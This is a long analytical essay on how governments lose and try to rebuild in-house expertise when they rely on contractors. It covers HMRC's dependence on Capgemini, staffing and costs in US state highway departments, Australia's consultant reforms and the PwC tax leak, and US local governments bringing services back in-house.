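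By June 2016, according to Dearnley, the exit had delivered £320 million in financial benefits, about 30 percent of the total he expected. HMRC had once hoped to bring 3,100 staff in-house, but RCDTS had only 787 permanent staff in its final year, about a quarter of that number. When HMRC closed the company, 565 of them joined the department in December 2022, as Civil Service World's *HMRC adds 565 staff with ‘skills in short supply’* reports. The other 222 moved to Fujitsu or BT, which took over some of the work HMRC had brought in-house, such as the helpdesk and network services.

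### What still depends on Capgemini

Dearnley had told MPs that about a fifth of Aspire would continue until 2020 and that a further extension was unlikely. But Capgemini (2019) announced another extension, and its old contract did not expire until June 2022. By then HMRC had signed a new £214.5 million contract with the company without holding a competition. In the Cabinet Office's notice, *Core Business Platform Support and Maintenance Services* (2022), HMRC argued that only Capgemini could support the systems, because it had 18 years of experience with them. They included systems for self-assessed income tax, tax credits, debt collection, inheritance tax and student loans. Some relied on old technology that fewer and fewer people knew how to maintain.

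HMRC planned to need less of this support as it replaced or modernised the systems. Instead, in July 2025, it raised the contract's value by £107.3 million to £321.8 million, arguing that changing supplier was "not feasible for technical reasons". The increase was 50 percent, the maximum allowed without a new competition under the rules HMRC relied on.

HMRC had a legal motive to stress its dependence, since it could avoid a competition only by showing that switching was impractical. But if its argument was even roughly right, this is the kind of lock-in the suspected chain predicts, in which a supplier has knowledge that neither the department nor any competitor has. Part of the problem is the software's age, which would have made it somewhat hard to replace even if HMRC's own staff had maintained it. AI tools that rewrite old software might eventually make such systems cheaper to replace.

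The dependence is also much smaller than it was. The enlarged contract averages about £64 million a year over five years, compared with £813 million a year for Aspire up to March 2014. Capgemini has won other work from HMRC. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's contracts website, lists a £100 million contract to January 2031 under which the company's teams work with civil servants. Another notice on the site covers £172.4 million of data services until December 2029. In April 2026 HMRC chose Capgemini to lead a £600 million contact centre contract, according to *HM Revenue & Customs Awards Capgemini Contact Centre Contract*. Capgemini won that contract in a competition, so it is not by itself evidence of lock-in, although the company's long experience of the department may have helped.

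HMRC has found it easier to recover knowledge from individual contractors. In *HMRC claws back £1m cutting ties with outside tech suppliers*, Koopman (2026) reports that HMRC replaced more than 100 contractors on eight border and trade services in three weeks. Running costs fell by 18 percent, or £1 million a year, and HMRC now has its own documentation of how the services work. But it replaced the contractors with a service from another supplier, the consultancy Tecknuovo, so it gained documentation more than staff of its own.

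### Rebuilding expertise across the government

The Cabinet Office began to rebuild expertise for the whole government in 2011, when it set up the Government Digital Service with its own designers and software developers. The service launched the GOV.UK website in 2012, and within three years it had replaced 1,882 government sites. The service also developed One Login, a shared way to sign in to public services.

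The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) concluded that central teams had some success but little effect on the public sector as a whole. It attributed this to uneven funding, a lack of lasting support from senior leaders and a focus on central departments. The Government Digital Service had an easier task than HMRC in one respect, because it could build a new website beside the old ones, whereas HMRC had to keep collecting tax through the systems it wanted to replace.

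The review, which drew on a survey of 120 public organisations, showed how much the public sector still depended on outsiders. In 2023 the public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data, with less than 20 percent going to permanent staff and 55 percent to contractors, companies that run services, and consultants. The average contractor in central government cost three times as much as the average civil servant. Limits on staff numbers had made contractors easier to hire, much as staffing caps did in the United States. Low pay also made it harder to recruit permanent staff. Technical architects, who design computer systems, earned 35 percent less than in the private sector, and half of all recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed in 2024, up from 22 percent in 2019.

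Only 28 percent of respondents thought their organisation had enough in-house ability to monitor suppliers and improve their performance, though a single survey cannot show whether outsourcing caused this weakness. In-house capacity showed signs of recovery, as the share of central government's workforce in digital and data jobs had doubled since 2021 to about 6 percent. However, the estimated share of central departments' systems that were old rose from 26 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024.

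HMRC has meanwhile returned to long contracts. In October 2026 the American company Salesforce announced a 15-year agreement worth up to £2 billion (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). Salesforce will move HMRC's old systems for dealing with taxpayers onto one platform, where AI software will sort enquiries and do routine administration for caseworkers. The agreement is two years longer than Aspire, including Aspire's extension to 2017, but its maximum cost of about £133 million a year is far lower. Salesforce said that trained HMRC staff would take part in every decision about a taxpayer. HMRC will also need staff who understand the platform well enough to replace it.

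## Engineers in American state highway departments

The Coast Guard and HMRC ran into trouble for several reasons at once, so neither case shows how much expertise alone helps a government that buys from contractors. American highways provide better evidence, because state transportation departments buy much the same thing thousands of times and record what they paid. Private companies do most of the construction, while government engineers plan the projects and manage the contracts.

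Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, reports in *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (2024) that state highway employment fell by 40,000, or about 20 percent, between 1997 and 2020, while total state employment grew. The number of civil engineers working for governments barely changed between 1997 and 2022, but the number in private firms more than doubled. Over the same years, public spending on infrastructure rose from about $597 billion to $857 billion, in 2022 dollars. Liscow infers that private firms now do more of the government's engineering. This assumes that private clients' demand for civil engineers did not grow much faster than the government's.

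### How a state buys a road

The most common job for a state highway department is resurfacing. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) describes how departments contract for this work. An engineer, either on the department's staff or at a consulting firm, draws up plans and estimates the cost. The department then advertises the project with a list of the materials and work required, such as 406 gallons of the coating that helps new asphalt stick. Each bidder quotes a price for every item, the department multiplies prices by quantities, and the lowest total normally wins. During construction, engineers inspect the work and negotiate change orders, which alter the contract when the plans are wrong or the department wants something different.

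Bidders who cannot tell from poor plans what a job involves raise their prices to cover the risk, and the department pays again when it has to correct the plans. One Californian contractor had to redo work because the specified material performed badly, and the change order cost $404,250.

By the time construction starts, the bid has fixed most of the price. On a 12-mile resurfacing project in Minnesota, the winning bid was $2.50 million and the final cost was $2.58 million. An engineer who prevented every extra charge after the bid would have saved about $80,000, whereas better plans or one more bidder might have lowered the winning bid.

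### Staffing and consultants in 50 states

In 2022 Liscow, Slattery and Nober surveyed 123 officials covering all 50 states and 211 contractors in 47 states. Their paper *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (2025) reports that 88 percent of the officials and 59 percent of the contractors considered their state's department understaffed. The contractors' agreement is more telling, because officials have an obvious interest in saying so. The survey also found that 64 percent of officials and 78 percent of contractors thought relying on consultants raised costs. These consultants mostly design roads and inspect construction, unlike the management consultants governments hire for policy work.

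Some of the complaints describe a loss of oversight. One contractor said that outside inspectors would ask for the contractor's own quantities, copy them and go "back to the truck and watch YouTube". An official complained instead that consultants design too cautiously because they cannot risk any failure. But only about 13.5 percent of the officials and 3 percent of the contractors contacted replied, and people with grievances may have been more likely to do so. In 12 states, a single official's answers represented the whole department.

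The researchers then compared the answers with the cost of 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state, that began in 2018 or 2019. South Carolina paid about twice as much per lane-mile as neighbouring Georgia. After adjusting for climate, local wages, population density and project type, the researchers found that one more highway employee per 1,000 residents was associated with 26 percent lower costs.

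That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the average state had only 0.92 highway employees per 1,000 residents, so adding one per 1,000 would more than double its workforce. The estimate is also imprecise. If staffing had no relation to cost, chance would still produce a result this large more than one time in ten.

The result for consultants is statistically stronger. Of the 79 survey answers tested, opinions about consultants had the strongest relationship with cost, and the relationship held after a correction for the number of tests. Costs were 19 percent higher, or about $70,000 per lane-mile, where respondents blamed consultants more heavily by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between states). Consultants' fees cannot explain this, because the figures include only what the department paid the construction company. Liscow and colleagues suspect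 that mistakes in the plans and slow decisions during construction raise costs. But they measured opinions of consultants, not how much work consultants did, and officials in an expensive state may simply be more willing to blame them.

### What a good project head saves in California

California's transportation department, Caltrans, employs about 7,000 engineers and keeps records of who worked on which project. Liscow and colleagues used these records to study 1,733 highway projects. Each project had a project head, who was responsible from planning to completion, and a construction head, who tried to prevent overruns and delays once building began.

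No one had graded the engineers, so the researchers inferred their quality from their pay. Caltrans has rigid pay scales, and job title and year explain over 80 percent of the differences in pay and benefits. Within a job, engineers earn more as they gain experience, perform well and invest in their skills, so the researchers treated unexplained pay as a sign of quality. They then estimated an equation of this form:

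log(cost per mile) = *a* × construction head's quality + *b* × project head's quality + *c* × the two qualities multiplied together + controls

Projects cost 11 percent less per mile when the construction head was one standard deviation better. Projects led by an engineer at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14 percent less than those led by one at the 25th, a difference of $384,000 on the median project. Both estimates control for the project's length, type, location and year, and for the construction head's job title.

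The construction head's quality had no overall relationship with cost. Better construction heads reduced the average overrun by about 11 percent, but overruns averaged only 7.7 percent of the price, so this saved just 0.8 percent of total cost. A good construction head seemed to save more when paired with a good project head, although that estimate is less certain. In a preliminary analysis of 139 engineers who supervised resurfacing on site, the same researchers had also found a small effect, about 2.8 percent per standard deviation.

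Supervision may be worth more than these figures imply, because they measure what a road cost and not how long it lasted. An inspector who rejects thin asphalt might save no money at the time but a great deal ten years later. On cost alone, though, expertise mattered most before construction began. It also mattered most at that stage for the Coast Guard's Long-Range Interceptor, which had faulty specifications. A human in the loop who only approves an AI system's finished proposal is in a position more like the construction head's than the project head's.

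Project heads also seemed to matter more where few companies bid. The researchers defined a market as one type of project in one district. In markets where fewer than 10 percent of potential bidders took part, a project head who was one standard deviation better was associated with costs more than 20 percent lower, compared with about 5 percent in other markets.

Competition among many companies keeps prices down even if the project head is mediocre. When few companies compete, a good project head may attract another bidder by publishing clear plans, contacting companies or having a reputation for being easy to work with. Contractors said in the survey that some companies avoid certain engineers. Among resurfacing projects for which the researchers had the department's own cost estimate, each additional bidder was associated with about 8 percent lower costs. Expertise can therefore strengthen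 a government's bargaining power as well as its oversight. HMRC had to pay companies to compete with EDS, but a good project head may attract competition more cheaply.

The evidence for this difference between markets is tentative. The difference was only marginally significant, and two other measures of competition showed no clear difference. The bidding records began in 2018, so the researchers had to classify markets partly by bidding that took place after most of the projects.

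Pay is also an imperfect measure of quality. It may partly reflect seniority, though it tracked the researchers' rough measure of experience only loosely. Managers' choice of who leads each project could also distort the results, since weaker engineers would look worse than they were if they got the hardest projects. Caltrans staff said that managers give the hardest projects to stronger engineers, and the construction records support this. If so, the 11 percent figure is more likely to understate the value of a good project head than to exaggerate it.

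### When engineers retire

A second test uses retirements, so it does not rely on pay to measure quality. Liscow and colleagues compared Caltrans's 12 districts over 19 years. When an extra 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, projects awarded that year cost 4.3 percent more on average. The average overrun rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the average project took 11.7 days longer.

The median project's cost rose by a statistically insignificant 2.3 percent, though its overrun increased. Most of the added cost from losing experienced engineers may therefore come from a few expensive projects.

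An increase of 4.3 percent is surprisingly large. If all engineers had an equal share of the work, replacing 1 percent of them with colleagues one standard deviation worse would raise costs by only about 0.1 percent. To reconcile their two results, the researchers ran a simulation that assumed the retiring engineers would have led the district's largest projects, and costs rose by 6.2 percent. When they instead assigned the retirees at random to projects in the top quarter by size, simulated costs rose by 2.8 percent. The observed increase lies between these figures, so the two results can be consistent, but only if retirements disproportionately affect the biggest projects.

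Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The remaining engineers have more work until the department replaces their colleagues, and a staff shortage can raise costs even if those who remain are excellent. Liscow and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Warren, which found that retirements in federal purchasing offices raised the remaining staff's workload, and with it the risk of renegotiation and higher costs. Another possible explanation is that engineers retire to escape difficult projects, but pension rules probably determine most retirement dates, and the results held when the researchers controlled for the mix of projects.

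A study of federal agencies by Decarolis and colleagues (2020) largely avoids that last problem by using changes in competence that followed officials' deaths. More competent offices had fewer delays, lower cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Together with the Californian results, this is fairly strong evidence that a buyer with less expertise pays more.

### Does experience pay for itself?

Liscow and colleagues estimated the value of experienced engineers in two ways. The first estimate is that a project head one standard deviation better saves $1.44 million per project. The median project head handles 0.52 projects a year, so the annual saving is about $749,000. An average project head costs $154,000 a year in pay and benefits. Even at one project every three years, the saving would be about $475,000 a year, three times that cost.

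In the second calculation, 1 percent of the state's engineers, about 60 people, retire, and costs rise by 4.3 percent, or $80.2 million across California. If each retiree had cost $240,000 a year, near the top of the pay range, the state would save $14.4 million by no longer employing them. The added costs would be about 5.6 times the savings, before counting the cost of replacing the retirees.

Senior engineers can earn $210,000 to $380,000 in the private sector. Liscow and Slattery (2025), in *Fixing America’s Self-Inflicted Infrastructure Crisis*, argue that California would still save money if it raised the salary cap for its top engineers from $168,000 to $300,000 to keep them.

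The return depends heavily on project size. On the median project, one standard deviation of quality is worth roughly $300,000, or about $157,000 a year for someone who handles 0.52 projects a year. That would barely cover such a raise, and a state would also have to pay the higher salary to engineers who would have stayed anyway. The case for paying more is therefore much stronger for the people who lead the largest projects than for all engineers in the department.

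### Is outsourcing to blame?

The Californian results support the suspected link between a buyer's lower expertise and worse purchasing. Because they concern retirements rather than outsourcing, they do not show whether contracting out caused expertise to decline. California is also an unusual place to look for that effect, because Caltrans had only limited authority under the state constitution to hire outside engineers until the early 2000s.

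In many states, the loss of staff came before the outsourcing. All 50 departments completed a survey for GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways* (2008). For design work, 44 said a lack of their own staff was an important reason for contracting out, and only three said this about saving money. Staffing had stayed the same or fallen over five years in 38 departments. Georgia's department tried to compare the costs and benefits of contracting out, but gave up because it would have had to hire contractors whatever the result.

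A department that loses engineers hires consultants and also manages its projects worse, so costs would rise with consultant use even if the consultants did good work. The comparison is also difficult because departments tend to give consultants large and complicated projects. GAO found more contracting out of engineering in urbanised states, which may have more of these projects. It also reviewed studies comparing the costs of consultants and public employees, and found them too flawed to show which was cheaper in the long run.

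Contracting out could still turn a temporary shortage into a lasting one. In all ten states where GAO interviewed officials, they thought the trend might erode their departments' expertise and eventually their ability to oversee contractors. Of the 50 departments, 37 said that retaining key skills was an important reason for doing design work themselves. The interviewed officials knew their own staff well, but they were predicting a loss of expertise, and GAO did not measure one.

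California's high-speed railway is an extreme case of such dependence. Liscow describes a 2018 state audit which found that many of the project's contract managers did not do the job full-time and that consultants often oversaw the work. The state began construction before it had acquired the necessary land and arranged to move pipes and cables, which led to more than $600 million in cost overruns. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, some state employees reported to consultants. An agency with so few managers of its own might have struggled with any contractor, and the railway was far more complicated than a resurfacing job.

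Staffing cannot explain most of America's high construction costs, either. The cost per mile of building interstate highways more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, before highway employment began to fall in the late 1990s. In earlier research, Liscow and the economist Leah Brooks linked that increase to new laws and court rulings that gave residents more influence over projects. Commenting on the 2024 survey paper, Brooks said that the reason for high American costs "remains a pretty big unknown", according to The Bond Buyer's *State transportation departments face lack of capacity driving up infrastructure costs*. Liscow and colleagues suggest that experience may be so valuable partly because the rules are so complicated. If so, simpler rules might save some of the money that experienced engineers save now.

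### Rebuilding an engineering staff

There is much less evidence about regaining capacity than about losing it. Twelve departments told GAO they had more professional and technical staff than five years earlier, but the survey did not track whether their roads then cost less. The Californian study measured the effects of engineers leaving, not of a department deliberately hiring more.

Public transit offers some examples of what in-house staff can do. Liscow, drawing on research by Goldwyn and colleagues, contrasts Boston with Milan. Boston's transit agency initially had only four to six full-time employees managing the Green Line extension, the largest construction project in the agency's history. Nobody at the agency could restrain the consultants, who kept studying obviously unworkable options while the project grew. Milan's agency has built up so much planning and design expertise that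 it advises other cities, including some abroad.

In Italy, contracts for design and management typically cost about 10 percent as much as construction. In the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which consultants largely designed and managed, the figure was 21 percent. Italy also has low construction costs overall, but it differs from the United States in too many ways to attribute all of the savings to in-house engineers. Milan is good evidence that a public agency can develop expertise that others will pay for, but weaker evidence that an American agency would lower its costs to Italian levels by copying Milan.

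The federal Permitting Council, which coordinates approvals for large projects, did add staff, going from six permanent employees in 2020 to the equivalent of 16 full-time employees in 2023. The average time to prepare an environmental impact statement fell from about 4.8 years to 4.2 in 2022, but the government had introduced several other reforms that may have contributed, and the council handles permits rather than engineering.

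New recruits would probably take years to match the engineers a department has lost. In the Californian records, an engineer's estimated quality rose by about one standard deviation over the time researchers could observe it, an average of five years. The estimate relies on pay, so some of that increase may reflect seniority, but it gives a rough idea of how long learning takes.

A department could recover faster by hiring experienced people from private firms, where much of the growth in civil engineering has been. In *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, a 2026 presentation to Oregon legislators, Liscow recommended paying nearly as much as the private sector, hiring more staff and being hesitant to outsource planning. Slow hiring can be an obstacle too. Cleveland's transit authority lost applicants because its hiring process had 86 steps and took five months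 on average.

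## Consultants in the Australian public service

Governments also pay outsiders to analyse problems and recommend decisions, which is the contracted work most like what AI systems now do. A highway department can compare what it pays per mile with what its neighbours pay, but a department buying a policy paper has no such benchmark, so it has to rely more on its own knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Australia is a useful case because its government counted its outside workforce and then tried to shrink it.

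### Do organisations forget when others do the work?

*The Big Con* (2023), by Mazzucato and Collington, starts from the idea that organisations learn by doing. When consultants do an analysis, they gain the experience and take it to their next client. The department gets a report, but is less able to do the work, or to judge who should, when a similar problem comes up. Mazzucato and Collington accept that outside advice can be useful, but want governments to rebuild their own staff, write learning into contracts and make firms disclose conflicts of interest.

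The Australia Institute (2023), a think tank, describes a similar cycle, in which a department that knows too little to write a good tender gets worse advice and then struggles to replace the firm that gave it. The institute sees the heavy discounts firms offer on a first job as evidence of how much they gain from being the established supplier.

These accounts are plausible, but there is little quantitative evidence for them. *The Big Con* relies largely on case histories, and a collection of failures can't show how often consultants leave a client weaker. Consultants may also teach public servants. *How the public service should better use consultants*, an opinion article in the Canberra Times, argues that contracts could require consultants to work closely with departmental staff and so build skills in-house.

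One of the few statistical studies is *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (2019), by Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues. They compared spending on management consultants with efficiency at each of 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years from 2009–10. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient.

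Hospitals in trouble have more reason to hire consultants, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this. Four years may also be too short for some advice to show results, and total spending combines good projects with bad ones. Even if consultants did make the hospitals less efficient, that would not show that hospital managers had lost any skills. The study is stronger evidence that consultants don't reliably save money than that they cause deskilling.

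### Staffing caps and the outside workforce

Australia, like the United States, has limited the number of government employees. Its budget sets an average staffing level for each agency, which counts people on the agency's payroll but not workers paid by an outside company. According to the CPSU, a public servants' union, the government announced in 2015 that it would freeze staffing at 2006–07 levels, and agencies turned to contractors and labour hire (temporary workers employed through an outside company) to get round the cap.

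In 2019 an independent review gave four reasons for the public service's declining capability, according to the Australian National Audit Office. One was the growing use of contractors and consultants for core work previously done in-house. The union and the Labor ministers who later condemned this "shadow workforce" had an interest in blaming the previous government, but the review had raised a similar concern before Labor took office. In 2021 neither of the two agencies responsible for staffing and budgets could tell a Senate committee how many people worked in the public service through labour hire or similar contracts.

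The Labor government elected in 2022 ordered a count of outside workers in government. In May 2023 the Department of Finance (2023) announced that they had filled almost 54,000 full-time positions in 2021–22, about 27 percent of the government's workforce, at a cost of A$20.8 billion. A second count covered 2023–24 but left out companies that provide whole services.

| Type of outside worker | Positions, 2021–22 | Cost, 2021–22 | Positions, 2023–24 | Cost, 2023–24 |
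|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hire | 6,716 | $0.8 billion | 7,840 | $1.5 billion |
| Contractors (specialists working under an agency's direction) | 18,196 | $5.1 billion | 12,700 | $4.0 billion |
| Consultants (independent advisers) | 954 | $0.56 billion | 1,430 | $0.54 billion |
| Subtotal | 25,866 | $6.5 billion | 21,970 | $6.0 billion |
| Companies providing whole services | 28,045 | $14.3 billion | not counted | not counted |

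More than two thirds of the $20.8 billion went to companies providing whole services, such as cleaning, security and facilities management, rather than advice. The Department of Defence accounted for 76 percent of the total. Consultants in the strict sense filled fewer than 2 percent of the positions, but each full-time consultant position cost about $591,000 a year, roughly twice as much as a contractor's.

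Contractors also do analysis, so the figure for consultants understates how much analysis the government bought. Agencies could not classify more than half of their spending on contractors and consultants by occupation. Of the rest, $1.3 billion went on computing and only $82 million on policy. The government seems to have depended on outsiders much more for technology than for policy, though a few well-placed advisers can have great influence.

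### The PwC tax affair

The accounting firm PwC advised companies on how to limit their tax while one of its partners was advising the government on tax law. According to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), the partner, Peter Collins, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury in December 2013 so that he could take part in consultations on new laws against multinational tax avoidance. He attended confidential briefings while officials developed the laws.

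Collins passed confidential information to colleagues in Australia and abroad, and PwC used it to market ways around a law that took effect in January 2016. The firm earned at least $2.5 million from the first round of this work, and the scheme put $180 million a year in tax at risk.

By April 2016 the tax office already knew that companies were trying to avoid the new law, and later that year it sent formal notices to the big accounting firms. PwC withheld documents by making thousands of claims of legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. At the end of 2017, the tax office finally found hints in the firm's papers that Collins had broken his agreement.

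Secrecy rules then prevented the tax office from telling the Treasury what it had found, so it could express only general concerns. In February 2018, Collins signed a third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The tax office shared some documents with the police in March, but about a year later the two agencies jointly concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. In July 2020, the tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents.

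The board published its sanctions in December 2022, five years after the first hints, and the press reported them a month later. The full extent of the leak emerged in May 2023, when a senator's question led to the publication of 144 pages of the firm's internal emails. The emails showed that several partners had known about the misuse of the information. PwC's chief executive stood down within a week. That July, the firm named and removed eight partners, including him, according to Wong in *The world 'deserves the truth' behind PwC scandal*.

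Loss of skill explains little of this. The tax office had staff who could recognise avoidance within months of the law taking effect. The Treasury relied mainly on a signed agreement to guard against an adviser's strong conflict of interest. The agency that discovered the breach could not warn the one still consulting him. A company that supplied AI advice to a ministry and also served the businesses the ministry regulates could have a similar conflict, however expert the ministry's staff were.

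The government did not find PwC hard to replace. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) lists $353 million of new federal contracts for the firm in 2021–22 and only $0.3 million in 2024–25. PwC had sold its government business, which became Scyne Advisory, so some of the same people kept advising the government. But Scyne won only $69 million of contracts in 2024–25, about a fifth of PwC's earlier total. This is good evidence against lock-in for advice, at least where several large firms offer it. Accenture, whose government work includes large computer systems and very little that counts as consultancy, won more in 2024–25 than in 2021–22.

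### Bringing core work back

According to the Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025), the government converted 11,800 outside positions into public service jobs during its first term, from 2022 to 2025. The public service grew by about 39,000 employees over roughly the same period, so most of its growth did not come from conversions.

In October 2023 the government also introduced the Strategic Commissioning Framework, which requires that public servants normally do an agency's core work. Agencies may not use external workers to draft legislation, prepare cabinet submissions, lead policy work or serve on their executive teams. Each agency decides which of its other work is core.

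A draft of the rule also listed procurement and contract management among the work that agencies must not outsource. The Department of Finance had both moved to a list of work to bring back in-house as a priority, because the public service "does not have capacity to meet this demand". The government was relying on outsiders to buy from and manage other outsiders, and it could not quickly stop. It has since tried to train more buyers, and by November 2025 the Department of Finance (2026) had held 372 training sessions on procurement and contracts, with over 11,700 attendances.

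Agencies promised to cut spending on outsourced core work by $527.6 million in 2024–25. The Australian Public Service Commission's *2025 Public Update* (2025) reports that they cut it by $542.3 million. Defence and the tax office accounted for almost three quarters of the reduction, while about a third of the agencies with targets made no more than 60 percent of the cuts they had promised. The most common reason for falling short was that they could not recruit. Agencies had to pay employees to do the work instead, so the reductions were not savings.

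One of the insourced jobs was maintaining the computer system that the Department of Finance uses to prepare the federal budget. iTnews' *Finance to save $17m by 2029 through IT insourcing* reports that the department expected its staff to be better able to improve the system once they ran it, which is the learning-by-doing argument in practice.

The National Audit Office reported in September 2026 that the rule was only "partly effective". The target covered less than 3 percent of the roughly $20 billion the government spends on outsiders each year, and an agency could meet its own target while spending more. One agency told the auditors that the commission had suggested an agency could name a single contract, let it end and count its value as a reduction, even if it spent more on the same kind of work through other contracts.

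The auditors examined the 22 agencies with the largest targets. These agencies' combined spending on consultants, contractors and labour hire fell by only 1.9 percent in 2024–25, and 12 of the 22 spent more than the year before. By the following year, 62 of 105 agencies said they outsourced little or no core work, but some may only have changed their definition of core work. The share of agencies that counted any human resources work as core fell from 65 to 49 percent in a year.

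The commission's own evaluation did not assess whether the public service had become more capable. Almost 70 percent of agencies told the commission they had transferred knowledge from outside workers to employees, but the commission did not check their answers. Australia has therefore shown that a government can bring thousands of jobs in-house within a few years, but not yet that doing so restores the lost expertise.

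### A partial return to outsiders

The value of new federal consultancy contracts fell from $807 million in 2021–22 to $575 million a year later, when the PwC affair became public. It then rose to $846 million in 2024–25, higher than before the reforms. Total government purchasing grew much faster, so consultancy's share still fell from 1.03 to 0.81 percent. These figures are the value of contracts when agencies signed them, not what agencies eventually spent. They also include work by public bodies, such as the largest consultancy contract of 2024–25, which went to the government's own health statistics institute.

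The four largest accounting firms won 51 percent less in federal contracts of all kinds in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. KPMG's consulting revenue fell 16.9 percent in its 2026 financial year, partly because governments were using fewer consultants, according to Michael West Media's *Scandal-hit KPMG rakes in billions, slashes jobs*.

The two workforce counts also suggest a modest decline, with consultants, contractors and labour-hire workers filling about 15 percent fewer positions in 2023–24 than two years earlier. The Department of Finance warns against comparing the counts directly, because agencies had improved their records and the first count may have missed people, in which case the real decline was larger. But spending on labour hire almost doubled, so some agencies may have replaced consultants or contractors with labour-hire workers.

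Labour hire and other temporary work have grown since then. *Union slams 'letting agencies off the hook' as labour hire contracts soar*, a July 2026 Canberra Times article republished by the CPSU, reports that contracts for temporary personnel rose by 52 percent in a year, to $3.53 billion. Spending on temporary computing staff nearly tripled in three years. The article attributes a wider boom in contracting partly to slow public service hiring. That same month, the government dropped the requirement for agencies to set targets for bringing core work back in-house. The commission defended the change, arguing that most agencies had little left to bring back.

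A staffing cap can quickly push work out of government, but removing the cap doesn't bring the work back if agencies can't hire the people they need. The shortage is worst in computing, where Australia already depended most on outsiders.

### Consultants on the government's payroll

In late 2023 the government set up its own management consultancy, Australian Government Consulting, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its staff work on problems that are rare in any one agency but common across the public service, so they can gain experience they could not get in a single agency. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Australian Government Consulting*, the unit completed 19 projects with 11 agencies in 2024–25, including one on shortages of medical products. Agencies would otherwise have hired private consultants for this work.

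Clients of the in-house consulting unit rate it better than private consultants 80 percent of the time, according to Public Sector Network's *The APS of 2027 is being built right now*, though agencies that chose an in-house team may be inclined to like it. The unit is tiny compared with the market. It saved about $3.6 million in its first year, when agencies signed consultancy contracts worth roughly 190 times as much. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australian government consulting and best laid plans* criticises the unit as too much like a "silver bullet" for a long decline in capability. The unit may do more good by improving how agencies buy advice, and it has written a guide to help them.

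Britain tried something similar, but the Cabinet Office closed its Government Consulting Hub in early 2023, less than two years after opening it in 2021. Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, had strongly supported the idea. He complained in 2020 that relying on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its brightest people of challenging work. He resigned in January 2022 over the government's handling of fraud in Covid loans, and the prime minister changed twice that year. The hub probably closed so soon mainly because it lost political support, since two years is hardly enough time to recruit a team, win departments' trust and show savings.

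The Australian unit has had steadier support. Before both the 2022 and 2025 elections, the party that created it promised to cut spending on consultants. It won both, so the unit has not yet been through a change of government.

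## Taking work back: American local services and English probation

Two other cases are more informative about recovery than Australia's. American towns and counties have moved services out of government and back again for decades, mostly without much disruption. The British government took back the supervision of offenders in England and Wales in June 2021, and by most measures the service then got worse.

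### Traffic in both directions

Most of the American evidence comes from one series of surveys. Every five years since 1982, the International City/County Management Association (ICMA) has asked local governments who provides each of 65 to 70 services, from road repair to parks. According to *Lessons Learned from ICMA's Alternative Service Delivery Surveys* (Warner, 2017), the surveys go to every county, every city with more than 25,000 people and some smaller places, and 1,200 to 1,600 of these governments reply. In these surveys, contracting out includes contracts with charities and neighbouring governments as well as companies.

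Mildred Warner, a planning scholar at Cornell University, and her colleague Amir Hefetz compared the answers of governments that responded to successive surveys to see which services they had contracted out or brought back. Between 1992 and 1997, governments newly contracted out about 18 percent of services and brought back about 11 percent. Between 1997 and 2002, they newly contracted out about 12 percent and brought back about 18 percent. If contracting out usually led to lock-in, governments should have brought back very few services.

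Governments took services back for mostly practical reasons. In the 2002 survey, about three quarters of the governments that had brought a service back complained of poor quality, and about half said the contract had saved too little. Warner (2023) describes this process as experimentation, in which local governments try the market and return to their own staff when the results disappoint them. Warner and Hefetz recount in *Privatization and the Market Role of Local Government* that in the early 1990s the executive of Chautauqua County, New York, privatised some services, took back others and shared some with neighbouring governments.

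In later data on 2,187 local governments, those with professional managers and more capacity were more likely to take work back, as were those that studied privatisation and took care over their contracts. Debt, unionisation and a sense of fiscal stress made no difference. This fits the suspected chain, since governments with more capacity were more likely to use their power of reversal. But larger governments were also more likely to bring work back, and they may simply have more contracts to end.

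The surveys probably exaggerate somewhat how often services change providers. A different official may fill in the form five years later and classify the same arrangement differently, which would look like a change of provider. The surveys also can't distinguish a town that wanted to leave its contractor but could not from one that was satisfied. They are good evidence that governments can take services back, but they don't measure how good the services were afterwards.

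### Why a town can change its mind

A town that hires a company to collect rubbish can easily tell whether the company is doing its job, because residents complain when it isn't. If the company fails, the town can hire another firm with similar lorries, or buy its own and hire drivers who learned the work elsewhere. It can also judge whether the price is reasonable by comparing it with what neighbouring towns pay.

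Many towns also keep doing part of the work themselves. Hefetz and Warner found that the share of services provided by a mixture of public staff and contractors rose from about 17 percent in 1997 to 24 percent in 2002. A town whose own crews cover half its districts knows what the work costs, can tell when a contractor's excuse is bad, and can credibly threaten to expand its own crews. Britain's Inland Revenue had no in-house computing work to compare with its contractor's.

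Under these conditions, contracting out can save money without the government losing control. *Competitive Tendering and Efficiency* (Domberger, Meadowcroft and Thompson, 1986) compared rubbish collection across councils in England and Wales. Costs were about 22 percent lower where a private company had won a competition for the work, and about 17 percent lower where the council's own workers had won. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from the competition, and councils whose own workers won kept the ability to collect rubbish themselves.

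In *Is Private Production of Public Services Cheaper than Public Production?*, Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010) pooled earlier studies of waste and water services and found no systematic cost advantage for private companies. The case for contracting out these services is therefore modest, but the risk is also limited because a town can usually reverse a mistake.

### Splitting probation in two

Probation has few of these safeguards. A probation officer supervises people who have left prison or are serving a sentence outside it. The officer judges how dangerous each person is, tries to prevent them from reoffending, and can start the process of returning them to prison. Good supervision prevents crimes, but prevented crimes are hard to count and even harder to credit to anyone.

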